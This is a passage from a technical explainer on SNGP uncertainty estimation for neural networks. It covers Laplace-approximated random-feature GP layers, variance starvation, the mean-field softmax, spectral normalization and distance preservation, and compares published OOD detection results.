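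For a new input with features (1, −1), the posterior variance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4. The prior variance is φᵀφ = 2, so 70% of it remains. At the training example (1, 1), the variance is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.6, or 30% of the prior value.

Now suppose both examples have label 1 in a binary classification problem. Minimizing the loss gives β = (0.63, 0.29), which corresponds to probabilities of 0.71 and 0.65 and weights of 0.20 and 0.23. The last column of the table keeps the same features but sets both probabilities to 0.999. A network can reach probabilities this high if the penalty on β during training is much weaker than α implies.

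| Features of the input | Prior variance | Regression | Classification, p = 0.71 and 0.65 | Classification, p = 0.999 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a training example | 2 | 0.60 | 1.32 | 1.995 |
| (1, 0), a training example | 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.998 |
| (1, −1), a new input | 2 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 1.999 |

Classification examples reduce the variance less than regression examples do, and examples that the network fits almost perfectly hardly reduce it at all.

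### One covariance matrix for all classes

A separate matrix for each class takes too much memory when there are many classes. For CIFAR-100, the CLINC chatbot queries and ImageNet, which have 100, 150 and 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues therefore use one shared precision matrix, in which each example has the weight p*(1 − p*), where p* is the largest of its class probabilities. The costs for 1,024 features and 1,000 classes are:

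| Covariance | Entries | Memory at 4 bytes per entry | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared matrix | 1.05 million | 4.2 MB | about 1 million |
| One matrix per class | 1.05 billion | 4.2 GB | about 1 billion |
| Full matrix with links between classes | 1.05 trillion | 4.2 TB | about 1 trillion |

The shared version takes little computation compared with the rest of a network. In the BERT model for CLINC, which has 2,048 random features, computing the features takes 1.6 million multiplications and computing the variance takes 4.2 million. BERT's twelve layers contain about 85 million weights, each used once per token, so a sentence of 32 tokens, the maximum in this experiment, takes about 2.7 billion multiplications. The random features and variance add about 0.2% to that. The one-off computations are also small. With 1,024 features and 50,000 training examples, accumulating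 H takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, and inverting it takes on the order of 10⁹.

The inverse of the shared matrix is a lower bound on the class covariances, not an upper bound as Liu and colleagues describe. The weight p(1 − p) rises until p = 0.5 and then falls symmetrically. If the largest probability, p*, is at most 0.5, the other probabilities are no larger, so their weights are no larger either. If p* is above 0.5, every other probability is at most 1 − p*, so its weight is at most p*(1 − p*). Each example therefore counts at least as much in the shared matrix as in any class's own matrix. This makes the shared matrix an upper bound on the class precisions, and inverting the matrices reverses the inequality.

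The gap can be large for low-probability classes. Suppose that 100 examples have the same single feature, equal to 1, and class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α = 1, the three per-class variances are 0.040, 0.045 and 0.100, whereas the shared variance is 0.040, which is too small by a factor of 2.5 for the third class. A shared variance also does not indicate which class is uncertain, although it can still serve as a single uncertainty score for the input.

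### Examples that the network fits well

Modern networks often fit their training set almost perfectly, which makes each example's weight, p(1 − p), tiny. At p = 0.999, an example has a weight of about 0.001, so 50,000 such examples count for about as much as 50 regression examples. An example at p = 0.5 has about 250 times as much weight as one at p = 0.999.

The effect on the variance depends on how widely the representations spread. Suppose the kernel amplitude and the prior precision are both 1, and a class has 5,000 training images at p = 0.999. If all of them have nearly the same representation, they add 5 to the precision in one direction of feature space, and the variance there falls from 1 to 1/6, or 0.17. If they spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each direction gains only 0.05, and the variance on the training images falls to 0.95, almost as high as it is far from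 them.

The small weights are justified because the labels provide almost no information about the exact size of a large logit. Once p is 0.999, raising the logit from 6.9 to 8 lowers the loss by less than 0.001. But the labels do rule out low logits, since the loss on each example would be 0.69 at a logit of zero. The true posterior is therefore lopsided, with a long tail toward high logits and a short one toward low logits, and a symmetric normal distribution fits it badly.

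Liu and colleagues point out that because the layer has a finite number of weights, the Laplace approximation becomes exact as the dataset grows, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In that limit, the data determine every weight precisely. A dataset equivalent to 50 examples is far from this limit when the layer has 1,024 features.

Some later descriptions of the layer leave out the weights for classification too and use H = αI + Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ. This is the posterior precision for regression with unit noise, not the Laplace posterior precision of a classifier. But for a fixed hidden representation, the resulting variance depends only on where the training examples lie, which is closer to the idea of distance awareness. Liu and colleagues start from this squared-loss formula when they show that their variance grows away from the data. With 5,000 images spread over 100 directions, the unweighted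 matrix gains 50 in each direction, and the variance there falls to 0.02, compared with 0.95 with the weights.

For the same trained network, the two formulas can therefore give variances that differ by a factor of 50 or more. The weighted formula gives low variance mainly in regions with many ambiguous training examples, while the unweighted formula gives low variance wherever there are many training examples of any kind. A paper that reports a posterior variance without stating which formula it used leaves out information needed to interpret it.

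### Variance starvation

An exact GP's variance returns to the kernel amplitude σ² far from the data, but a layer with D features may stay below that value. Far from the training data, the phases of the cosines are effectively unrelated to the training features. Each squared cosine then averages ½ and products of different cosines average zero, so the average of φφᵀ is (σ²/D)·I. The expected posterior variance is therefore

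E[v] = (σ²/D) · trace(Σ)

With a prior precision of 1, each eigenvalue of Σ equals 1 before training. Training examples reduce the eigenvalues in the directions their feature vectors span. If the data reduce 300 of 1,024 eigenvalues to nearly zero and leave the rest at 1, the trace is about 724, and the variance far from the data is about 71% of its prior value. If they reduce 900, the variance there falls to about 12%. An exact GP doesn't lose variance far from the data in this way, because it has infinitely many features and a finite dataset can't constrain them all.

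Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2017), in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, defined the problem as underestimating the scale of the variance compared with that of the mean. They approximated a one-dimensional GP with 1,000 Fourier features and drew the observations from one side of the input range. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations and worse with 1,000. With 5,000, the variance was very small compared with the mean, even where there were no observations. The exact GP gave proper bounds from the same observations.

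The trace formula helps explain this. A hundred observations can affect at most 100 of 1,000 directions, so at least 90% of the prior variance must remain at points far from the data. With 1,000 or more observations, there is no such guarantee. But the number of examples sets only an upper limit on the number of affected directions, because 5,000 copies of one example affect just one direction. A network trained on the 50,000 examples in CIFAR-10 typically has 1,024 features. If the representations of each class shrink to a single point, the examples affect only ten directions, and 99% of the prior variance still remains.

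Variance starvation is therefore worst when representations are diverse, but the layer cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without that diversity. The classification weights reduce starvation because examples with tiny weights barely lower the eigenvalues, but this also leaves the variance high near the data.

The harm from starvation depends on how the variance is used. If the variance is 0.3 far from the data and 0.01 near it, a detector that ranks inputs by variance still works well, although 0.3 is less than a third of what an exact GP with an amplitude of 1 would give. A probability or confidence interval computed from this variance would be too confident. Starvation is more harmful in Wang and colleagues' application because they use confidence bounds directly to choose the next experiment. They avoided the problem by dividing the input space into regions and fitting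 a separate model in each, with more features than observations.

Wilson and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2020. As *A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes it, the method draws a random function from the prior with Fourier features, then adds a correction that makes the function fit the observations. The correction uses the exact kernel, so it vanishes far from the data and the variance there returns to its full prior value. However, computing the correction requires solving a system with the N × N kernel matrix, which the random-feature layer was built to avoid.

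In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the geometry of a fixed feature space. Their reinforcement learning method uses random Fourier functions without computing a posterior over the weights of these functions. It adds a fixed random function to a trainable network and trains the sum to fit the data, repeating this for several random functions. The sums agree where there are data and differ elsewhere.

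On an artificial regression problem with clustered training points, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the spread of ten such sums grew between the clusters, while the spread of an ordinary ten-member ensemble collapsed there. The test favored the random Fourier functions because a GP had generated the data.

### Sampling and the mean-field softmax

Regression can use the mean and variance directly, but a classifier needs probabilities. The correct probabilities are the softmax averaged over the normal distribution of the logits. This average has no closed form.

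Sampling approximates the expected softmax probabilities. For each sample, the program draws one logit per class from a normal distribution with mean φᵀβₖ and variance v, then applies the softmax. It then averages the probabilities across samples. This needs no further passes through the network, because the means and the variance are already available.

The mean-field softmax replaces the sampling with a single formula:

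p(y | x) = softmax(logits / √(1 + λv)), with λ = π/8

The constant comes from the binary case. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is close to Φ(g·√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If g is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of Φ(ag) is exactly Φ(am/√(1 + a²v)). Setting a² = π/8 and converting back to the logistic function gives the formula.

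For a binary logit of 4, the probability of class 1 falls as the variance grows:

| Variance of the logit | Divisor √(1 + πv/8) | Adjusted logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 1.80 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

At a variance of 10, numerical integration gives 0.865 and the formula gives 0.858, so the approximation is good here. Sampling is unbiased but noisy. The probabilities computed from individual samples have a standard deviation of 0.24 here, so the average of 10 samples has a standard error of 0.08, and reducing that below 0.01 takes about 600 samples.

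The formula is less accurate with more than one logit. Suppose two classes have logits of 2 and −2, each with an independent error of variance 10. The difference is 4, as before, but its variance is 20, so the binary formula gives the first class a probability of 0.79. The mean-field softmax uses the variance of a single logit and gives 0.86. Tuning λ or the kernel amplitude can compensate for this factor of two in the variance. When the classes share one variance, the mean-field softmax divides every logit by the same number, so it changes the confidence but never the predicted class.

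Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the mean-field softmax performed similarly, and they reported results for the latter because it is more widely applicable. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that, for a given accuracy, the time and memory sampling needs at every prediction grow in proportion to the number of classes. They also find the existing closed formulas, including the mean-field softmax, less accurate than their own.

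Their remedy changes the output function. Mucsányi and colleagues replace the exponential in the softmax with the logistic function or with Φ, whose averages over a normal distribution have a good approximation and an exact formula, respectively. With the logistic function, the probability of class c is

p_c ≈ s_c / (s₁ + … + s_K), where s_c is the logistic function of m_c/√(1 + πv_c/8)

and m_c and v_c are the mean and variance of the class's logit. The error of this formula has two sources. One is the approximate average of the logistic function, and the corresponding term in their error bound does not grow with the number of classes. With Φ, it is zero. The other comes from dividing one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, and it disappears as the variance of the sum in the denominator goes to zero.

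Applying the same method to the ordinary softmax shows why the output function has to change. The average of e^g is e^(m + v/2), so the approximate probability would be proportional to e^(m_c + v_c/2). If all classes share one variance, the factor e^(v/2) cancels, and the result is the softmax of the means, which doesn't depend on the variance.

On artificial logits, the new formulas came closer to a 10,000-sample reference than the earlier approximations. However, the softmax standard deviations in this test were at most 0.5 (a variance of 0.25), so it does not cover the large variances that an SNGP model should produce far from its training data. The test also compares each formula with the reference for its own output function. It therefore shows that the new averages are easier to compute accurately, but not that the mean-field softmax gives SNGP poor probabilities. Using the new functions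 also requires training the network with them, so they cannot be applied as a correction to a finished softmax model.

### Tuning the kernel amplitude

The mean-field softmax divides the logits by a factor that depends on the variance, much as temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides all logits by one constant. Calibration therefore depends on the kernel amplitude, which Liu and colleagues tune by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on a small held-out set from the training distribution. They use held-out data because a network that overfits its training set gives unreliable variance estimates there.

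Liu and colleagues report widely varying best values for what they list as the kernel amplitude: 20 for CIFAR-10, 7.5 for CIFAR-100, 1 for ImageNet, 0.1 for CLINC and 0.001 for genomic sequences. They attribute the differences to the kind of data, the network and the method of accumulating the precision matrix. No default value is therefore safe for a new task, and the absolute size of the variance means little before tuning.

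Liu and colleagues also found that the amplitude had little effect on OOD detection. They suggest this is probably because multiplying all uncertainties by a constant does not change their order. The order is preserved exactly when the variance itself is the score and every variance changes by the same factor, but neither condition strictly holds in their experiments.

Their main detection score is the largest class probability, which depends on both the logit and the variance. Suppose input A has a binary logit of 6 and a variance of 1, while input B has a logit of 4 and a variance of 0.1. The mean-field formula gives them confidences of 0.994 and 0.981. Multiplying both variances by 100 changes the confidences to 0.72 and 0.86, which reverses their order.

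Raising the kernel amplitude σ² increases the posterior variance mainly for inputs far from the data, unlike a temperature, which acts on all inputs. In a single direction of feature space with prior precision 1 and total example weight n, the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + nσ²). Raising σ² from 1 to 100 raises the variance from 1 to 100 where n is zero, but only from 0.0196 to 0.0200 where n is 50. Multiplying the computed variance by a constant, or changing λ, affects all inputs in proportion and needs no retraining.

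Held-out data from the training distribution are therefore a weak basis for choosing the amplitude. They mostly lie where the training examples have already reduced the variance, and provide no direct evidence about the right variance for inputs unlike them. A model tuned on such data can be well calibrated on similar inputs while its confidence on unfamiliar ones remains largely arbitrary.

### Errors in practice

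The precision matrix is a running sum, so a program that updates it in every epoch must reset it to αI at the start of each one. Liu and colleagues trained for 250 epochs on CIFAR. Without the reset, a run of that length would count every example 250 times and make the variance near the data up to 250 times too small. Features from early epochs, when the representations were different, would also reduce the variance in directions that the final network no longer uses.

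For ImageNet and other large tasks, Liu and colleagues replace the sum with a moving average over batches. The matrix starts at 0.001·I, and after each batch the new matrix is 0.999 times the old one plus 0.001 times the batch's contribution. They warn that the two constants can affect the result in complicated ways and recommend checking the average against the exact sum in small experiments.

The moving average tends to the average contribution of a batch rather than the sum over the dataset. With 1.28 million images in batches of 256, it is about 5,000 times smaller than the sum. The prior term also shrinks with every update, so the variance in directions without data keeps growing as long as training continues. After one epoch of 5,000 batches, the prior term is less than 1% of its initial value. Amplitude tuning can correct the matrix's overall scale but not the changing ratio between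 its prior and data terms.

The 2022 paper's notation is also inconsistent in two places. In the moving average, a footnote multiplies the new batch's term by the constant, while the appendix multiplies the old matrix by it. Using 0.999 in the footnote's version would discard almost everything except the last batch. The second inconsistency is that τ is the prior variance of the output weights in the training loss, but it multiplies the identity in the precision matrix, where the prior precision 1/τ belongs. These are equal only when τ is 1. With τ = 0.001, the correct prior precision is 1,000, and copying the formula literally would make it a million times too small.

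Rounding errors can also make the inverse of H inaccurate. If 50,000 unweighted examples have nearly identical feature vectors of length 1, the largest eigenvalue of H is about 50,000. With a prior precision of 0.001, the smallest is 0.001, so their ratio is 5 × 10⁷. Single-precision arithmetic has about seven significant digits, too few to invert such a matrix reliably. Double precision or a larger prior precision solves this with little extra computation, since the matrix is inverted only once.

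## Preserving distances in the hidden layers

The variance from a random-feature GP layer depends on an input only through its hidden representation. Hidden layers can map clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation, which is called feature collapse. If this happens to an unfamiliar input and a training example, the GP layer gives both nearly the same variance. SNGP constrains the hidden weights to prevent feature collapse.

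### How collapse hides unfamiliar inputs

In the two-point GP from the first section, the training inputs were 0 and 2, and the posterior variance was 0.09 at both. We can add a second coordinate to each input, so that the training inputs are (0, 0) and (2, 0), and let the hidden layers keep only the first coordinate. The input (0, 50) is 50 length scales away from the nearest training example, and a GP on the raw inputs would give it a variance of 1.00. But its hidden representation is 0, the same as the first training example's, so the output layer gives it a variance of 0.09. A different output layer would not help, because any function of h gives equal results for equal representations.

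Ordinary training permits this because the loss rewards only what helps to predict the label. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the logits, which must keep growing to drive the training loss toward zero. A network can enlarge them by stretching the hidden space along the few directions that separate the classes, which makes differences in all other directions small by comparison. Accuracy on ordinary test data does not suffer, so standard validation does not reveal the problem.

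Liu and colleagues illustrate this with networks of six residual layers trained on the two-moons problem. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the hidden representations, the unconstrained network places OOD points close to training points, while the network with spectral normalization keeps them apart. Because t-SNE keeps near neighbors together but distorts longer distances, the plot can illustrate collapse but doesn't measure it.

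Hidden layers can also fail in the opposite way, by moving a representation too far in response to faint noise. The output layer then gives a high variance for a familiar photograph.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A mapping h is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound limits the effect of small disturbances.

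Residual networks offer a simple way to obtain both bounds. A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is a small network. Suppose that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, its Lipschitz constant. The difference between two outputs is x − x′ plus a change of length at most α‖x − x′‖. By the triangle inequality,

(1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖

If α is below 1, no block can merge two different inputs. In a stack of blocks the factors multiply. The networks that Liu and colleagues compared with an exact GP in the first section had 12 residual layers, twice as many as those in the t-SNE picture. Twelve layers give these bounds:

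| α per block | Smallest possible factor after 12 blocks | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

With α = 0.9, two inputs one unit apart could end up 10⁻¹² or 2,200 apart without violating the guarantee. A kernel has practically the same value at a distance of 10⁻¹² as at zero, so the theorem rules out exact collapse but not collapse in practice. With α = 0.1 the bounds are informative, but each block changes its input very little. Liu and colleagues warn that too strict a bound pushes the network toward the identity mapping and harms its accuracy. Their formal statement also allows α = 1, which makes the lower bound zero and therefore uninformative.

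The worst case is unlikely because all twelve blocks would have to shrink the same difference as much as possible. If each block instead added a change perpendicular to the difference and 0.9 times as long, the distance would grow by a factor of 1.35 per block and 35 overall. Trained networks may therefore preserve distances far better than the theorem guarantees, but only measurements can show whether they do.

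### Spectral normalization step by step

The largest singular value of a weight matrix W, also called its spectral norm, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Common activation functions such as the rectifier do not increase distances, so a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of its weights. Spectral normalization keeps this norm below a chosen bound c. After each training step, the program does the following for each matrix:

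1. It takes a unit vector v, stored from the previous training step.
2. It computes Wv and rescales the result to length 1, which gives u.
3. It computes Wᵀu and rescales the result to length 1, which gives a new v.
4. It takes the length of Wv as its estimate of the spectral norm.
5. If the estimate exceeds c, it multiplies W by c divided by the estimate. Otherwise it leaves W unchanged.

Steps 2 and 3 form one round of power iteration, which turns v toward the direction that W stretches most. For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and v starts with equal components. One round makes the first component nine times the second and gives an estimate of 2.98, close to the true norm of 3. With c = 0.95, the two factors shrink from 3 and 1 to 0.955 and 0.318. The first slightly exceeds the bound of 0.95 because power iteration approaches the true norm from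 below. Liu and colleagues found that one round per training step is enough. The weights change little between steps, so the stored vector stays close to the right direction.

Rescaling shrinks all singular values in the same proportion, so if a matrix's output does not depend on the second coordinate, it still does not after rescaling. The protection against collapse therefore comes from the skip connection, which adds the input x to g(x). In a network without skip connections, spectral normalization gives only the upper bound.

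### Where the guarantee stops

In real networks, α can differ from c for several reasons. For example, when g contains two weight matrices, its Lipschitz constant α can be as large as the product of their norms. A bound of 0.95 on each norm then gives α ≤ 0.90, but a bound of 2 allows α = 4.

For a convolution, the relevant matrix is the large one that maps a whole image to a whole feature map, but programs often normalize the small table of kernel weights instead. A 3 × 3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 has length 1 as a list of numbers, yet it multiplies a uniform gray image by 3 away from the edges. A program that normalizes the list to length 1 would therefore leave this kernel unchanged, even though the convolution can triple distances.

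Batch normalization, which divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor, can also undo the constraint. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learned factor is 1, distances in that channel grow tenfold. In transformers, bounding the weight matrices does not bound the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that this constant is infinite when the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

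Liu and colleagues say convolutional networks need a looser bound, probably because the control of convolutions is imprecise and because of the effects of batch normalization and dropout. For dense layers, such as those in a Transformer, they recommend a c between 0.95 and 1. For convolutions, they suggest trying 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and upwards, then keeping the smallest value that preserves the original accuracy. They use c = 6 for their Wide ResNet, a convolutional residual network, on CIFAR.

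The theorem gives no useful lower bound at c = 6. Each residual branch of a Wide ResNet has two main convolutions, so a norm of 6 in each allows α = 36 even before batch normalization, which makes 1 − α negative. The selection rule also uses only accuracy, not a measure of how well the network preserves distances. Any benefit at c = 6 therefore has to be shown by experiment.

### Fewer dimensions and coarser images

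The theorem for residual blocks also requires the input and representation to have the same number of dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, which the Wide ResNet 28-10 used by Liu and colleagues reduces to 640. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no mapping from a space to one of lower dimension can be bi-Lipschitz.

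For small changes to an image, the network acts approximately as a matrix with 640 rows and 3,072 columns. At least 2,432 independent directions of change in the image therefore leave the representation the same, to a first approximation. One can move far from the original image while hardly changing the representation by taking many small steps along such directions and recomputing the directions at each step.

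Liu and colleagues accept this in their 2022 paper and aim only for approximate preservation. They argue that real data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels, and that a large reduction in dimension can preserve distances. This argument is reasonable for pairs of ordinary photographs but weaker for OOD inputs, which may lie off that surface.

Smith and colleagues ask instead which distances a convolutional network keeps. Most such networks shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second row and column. Dropping pixels can merge different patterns. For example, the rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. But dropping pixels leaves low frequencies, the slow variations across the image, largely intact. A network with two such layers can still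 represent frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum.

Smith and colleagues' main theorem states that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances up to a factor if the branch g has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and the difference between the two images is dominated by low frequencies. This second condition means that the low band holds more of the difference than any other band of equal width. For the theorem to cover a whole network, the condition must also hold for the feature maps at each later block, which they do not prove. The factors multiply from block to block as before, so with α = 0.9 the guaranteed factor after twelve blocks is again 10⁻¹².

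Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with bounds from 0.9 to 9 and without normalization. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies dominated in 66% of the images and in 17% to 95% of the feature maps, depending on the block and the bound. The theorem's conclusion, that the branch reduces low-frequency distances, still held for every tested pair of CIFAR-10 images in every block.

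However, the same was true of the CIFAR-10 networks without spectral normalization, so this property can't explain why normalization would improve uncertainty there. On MNIST, the bound mattered in the first block. The property held there for all inputs with bounds below 1, for 55% with a bound of 6, and for 60% without normalization, so a bound of 6 had no visible advantage over none. The tests also compared images from the same dataset, whereas OOD detection depends on distances between training images and unfamiliar ones.

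Smith and colleagues then searched directly for collapsed pairs, which are different images with nearly the same representation. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, their algorithm takes random steps and removes from each step the part that would change the distance between the new and original representations. A change of 4.47 in the image moved the representation by 0.89 with a bound of 0.9 and by 0.71 with a bound of 6. Low-frequency changes moved it even less, by 0.63 and 0.50 respectively, although the theory suggests that these changes should be preserved best. When they inserted filters after every block to remove high frequencies, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that barely moved the representation, but accuracy fell sharply.

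Normalization did not improve OOD detection in these networks either. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.956 without normalization and 0.930 with a bound of 6, a difference within the reported error ranges. With CIFAR-100 as a near-OOD set, it fell from 0.902 without normalization to 0.892 with a bound of 6 and 0.869 with a bound of 0.9, the strict bound that the theory calls for. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by about one percentage point at 0.9. Smith and colleagues included these figures to check their training setup, so the figures do not directly test a GP layer.

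### Pixel distance and semantic distance

Spectral normalization acts on the straight-line distance between pixel values, or between the numbers that encode a sentence, regardless of meaning. Even if it preserved these distances perfectly, they would not be the distances a user cares about, as the earlier examples of the noisy photograph and the inserted "not" showed.

Liu and colleagues reply with the proposition that if the hidden layers preserve surface distance within fixed bounds, they also preserve semantic distance, within bounds that loosen as the two distances differ more. Suppose two sentences are 1 unit apart on the surface and 100 units apart in meaning. A lower bound of L₁ on the surface scale then becomes L₁/100 on the semantic scale. The proposition is correct, but it only restates the surface guarantee in other units. The guarantee is weakest when a small edit reverses the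 meaning, which is when a semantic distance is most needed.

Their other reply concerns data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its examples. They describe spectral normalization as a loose guarantee over the whole input space, and augmentation as a stronger one near the training data, because a person has chosen which alterations should and should not matter. They tested this with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of an image:

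| Detection of SVHN, AUROC | Without AugMix | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| DNN-GP trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| SNGP trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| DNN-GP trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.855 |
| SNGP trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

AugMix improved every result by more than spectral normalization did. Liu and colleagues write that AugMix narrows the gap between DNN-GP and SNGP, as one would expect if AugMix and spectral normalization correct the same problem. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 had to detect SVHN, the gap grew from 0.011 to 0.015, although both differences are smaller than the reported variation of about 0.02. For the same networks, the gap in ECE fell from 0.004 to zero.

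It is also unclear whether AugMix works by preserving distances. It alters images without changing their labels, so the network learns which differences to ignore. It provides no pairs of similar images that the network should keep apart.

### Gradient penalties

The main alternative to spectral normalization leaves the weights free and penalizes the network when its output responds too strongly or too weakly to the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used this two-sided gradient penalty in 2020 in a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, which classifies an input by the distance of its representation from a center for each class. In its usual form, the penalty adds to the loss of each training example

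λ · (‖∇ₓ s(x)‖ − 1)²

where s(x) is a single number computed from the output, such as the sum of the class scores, ∇ₓ s(x) is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A gradient of length 3 costs 4λ, and a gradient of length 0 costs λ. A one-sided penalty would punish only gradients longer than 1 and so would not discourage a network from ignoring its input.

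Unlike spectral normalization, the penalty applies to the whole network, including its batch normalization and downsampling. However, it depends only on the length of the gradient at each training input. The function s(x) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though, like the collapsed network above, it does not depend on the second coordinate. Training also takes more computation because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

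Liu and colleagues compared the two constraints using the same output layer. They replaced DUQ's class centers, which are hard to train with many classes, with a random-feature GP layer and called the result DUQ-GP. On CIFAR-100, DUQ-GP had an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.112, while SNGP had an accuracy of 80.3% and an ECE of 0.030. They report that DUQ's penalty can destabilize the training of deep residual networks and seems to restrict the network too much on harder tasks. The comparison does not include DUQ with its original output layer.

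### DNN-GP against SNGP

The most direct way to test spectral normalization is to add it to a network and leave everything else the same. Liu and colleagues did this for networks with a dense output layer and for networks with a random-feature GP layer, averaging results over 10 training runs. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection. In the genomic task, the networks learn 10 classes of bacteria and must detect 60 classes discovered later.

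| Training data and OOD data | Dense | Dense, normalized | DNN-GP | SNGP | DUQ-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.789 |
| CLINC, out-of-scope queries | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 | – |
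| Genomic sequences, later classes | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 | – |

On images, the GP layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Spectral normalization changed the AUROC by −0.004 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by 0.011 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the reported variation is about 0.02 for each network. It made no difference on the near-OOD tests. These results suggest that it could be left out of a Wide ResNet without a measurable loss.

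On CLINC, by contrast, normalization raised the AUROC of the BERT model with a GP layer from 0.941 to 0.969 and lowered its ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. One possible reason for the difference is the bound, since the recommended value for dense layers is at most 1 and the Wide ResNet used 6. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, data and pretraining, and Liu and colleagues did not vary these separately.

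If normalization helped by making distances between representations meaningful, it should help a GP layer, which uses those distances, more than a dense layer, which does not. On CLINC, however, it raised the AUROC by nearly as much with the dense layer (0.025) as with the GP layer (0.028), and on genomic sequences it added 0.018 with either. These gains could come from regularization in general, meaning any constraint that keeps weights small and reduces overfitting. Calibration on CLINC fits the distance explanation better, because normalization lowered the ECE with the GP layer but raised it from 0.024 to 0.037 with the dense layer.

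### A test against ordinary regularization

An experiment in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, August 2026) separates the two explanations. It uses regression tasks that combine real tabular inputs with artificial targets. The researchers generate the targets from known random functions, so they can calculate how uncertain a model should be at each input. They score a method by the rank correlation between its epistemic uncertainty and this reference, where 1 means both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

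The experiment followed up on a large difference between two methods that both put a GP on learned features. A version of SNGP that also estimates noise reached a correlation of 0.65, while deep kernel learning reached 0.38. Spectral normalization was an obvious possible cause, but the two methods also build and approximate their GP layers differently.

Wizgall and colleagues therefore retuned each of eight other neural network methods in two ways, once with spectral normalization and once with strong weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. Weight decay served as the control. If normalization helped only because it regularizes, weight decay should help about as much.

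They first checked whether the hidden layers kept nearby inputs apart in proportion to their distances. Across the methods, normalization raised their measure of local distance preservation by 0.21, and weight decay raised it by 0.01. The effect on uncertainty depended on where a method's epistemic uncertainty comes from:

- For the four methods that compute it from the features of a single network, normalization raised the correlation with the model's expected excess error by 0.10 to 0.11. It raised the correlation with the variance of the functions still plausible after training by up to 0.26. Weight decay achieved at most half of this gain.
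- For ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which compute it from disagreement between predictions, normalization made no difference.

Regularization in general can therefore explain only part of the improvement. For two methods based on the Laplace approximation, Wizgall and colleagues also report that better distance preservation statistically accounted for the gain, and that the gain grew with network depth. Without normalization, deeper networks preserved distances less well, which left more room for improvement. Both methods are closely related to the random-feature layer, which also derives its variance from a Laplace approximation on learned features.

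This is the best evidence that spectral normalization works for the reason its designers gave, but the setting favors the method. Some of the artificial targets come from Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty depends on distances between inputs by construction. Straight-line distance is also a better guide to similarity for rows of a table than for the pixel values of images. The networks had at most four residual blocks, so the suggestion that normalization matters even more in large networks is an extrapolation. It also fits poorly with the Wide ResNet results, where a deep network gained almost nothing from normalization, perhaps because the bound was so loose.

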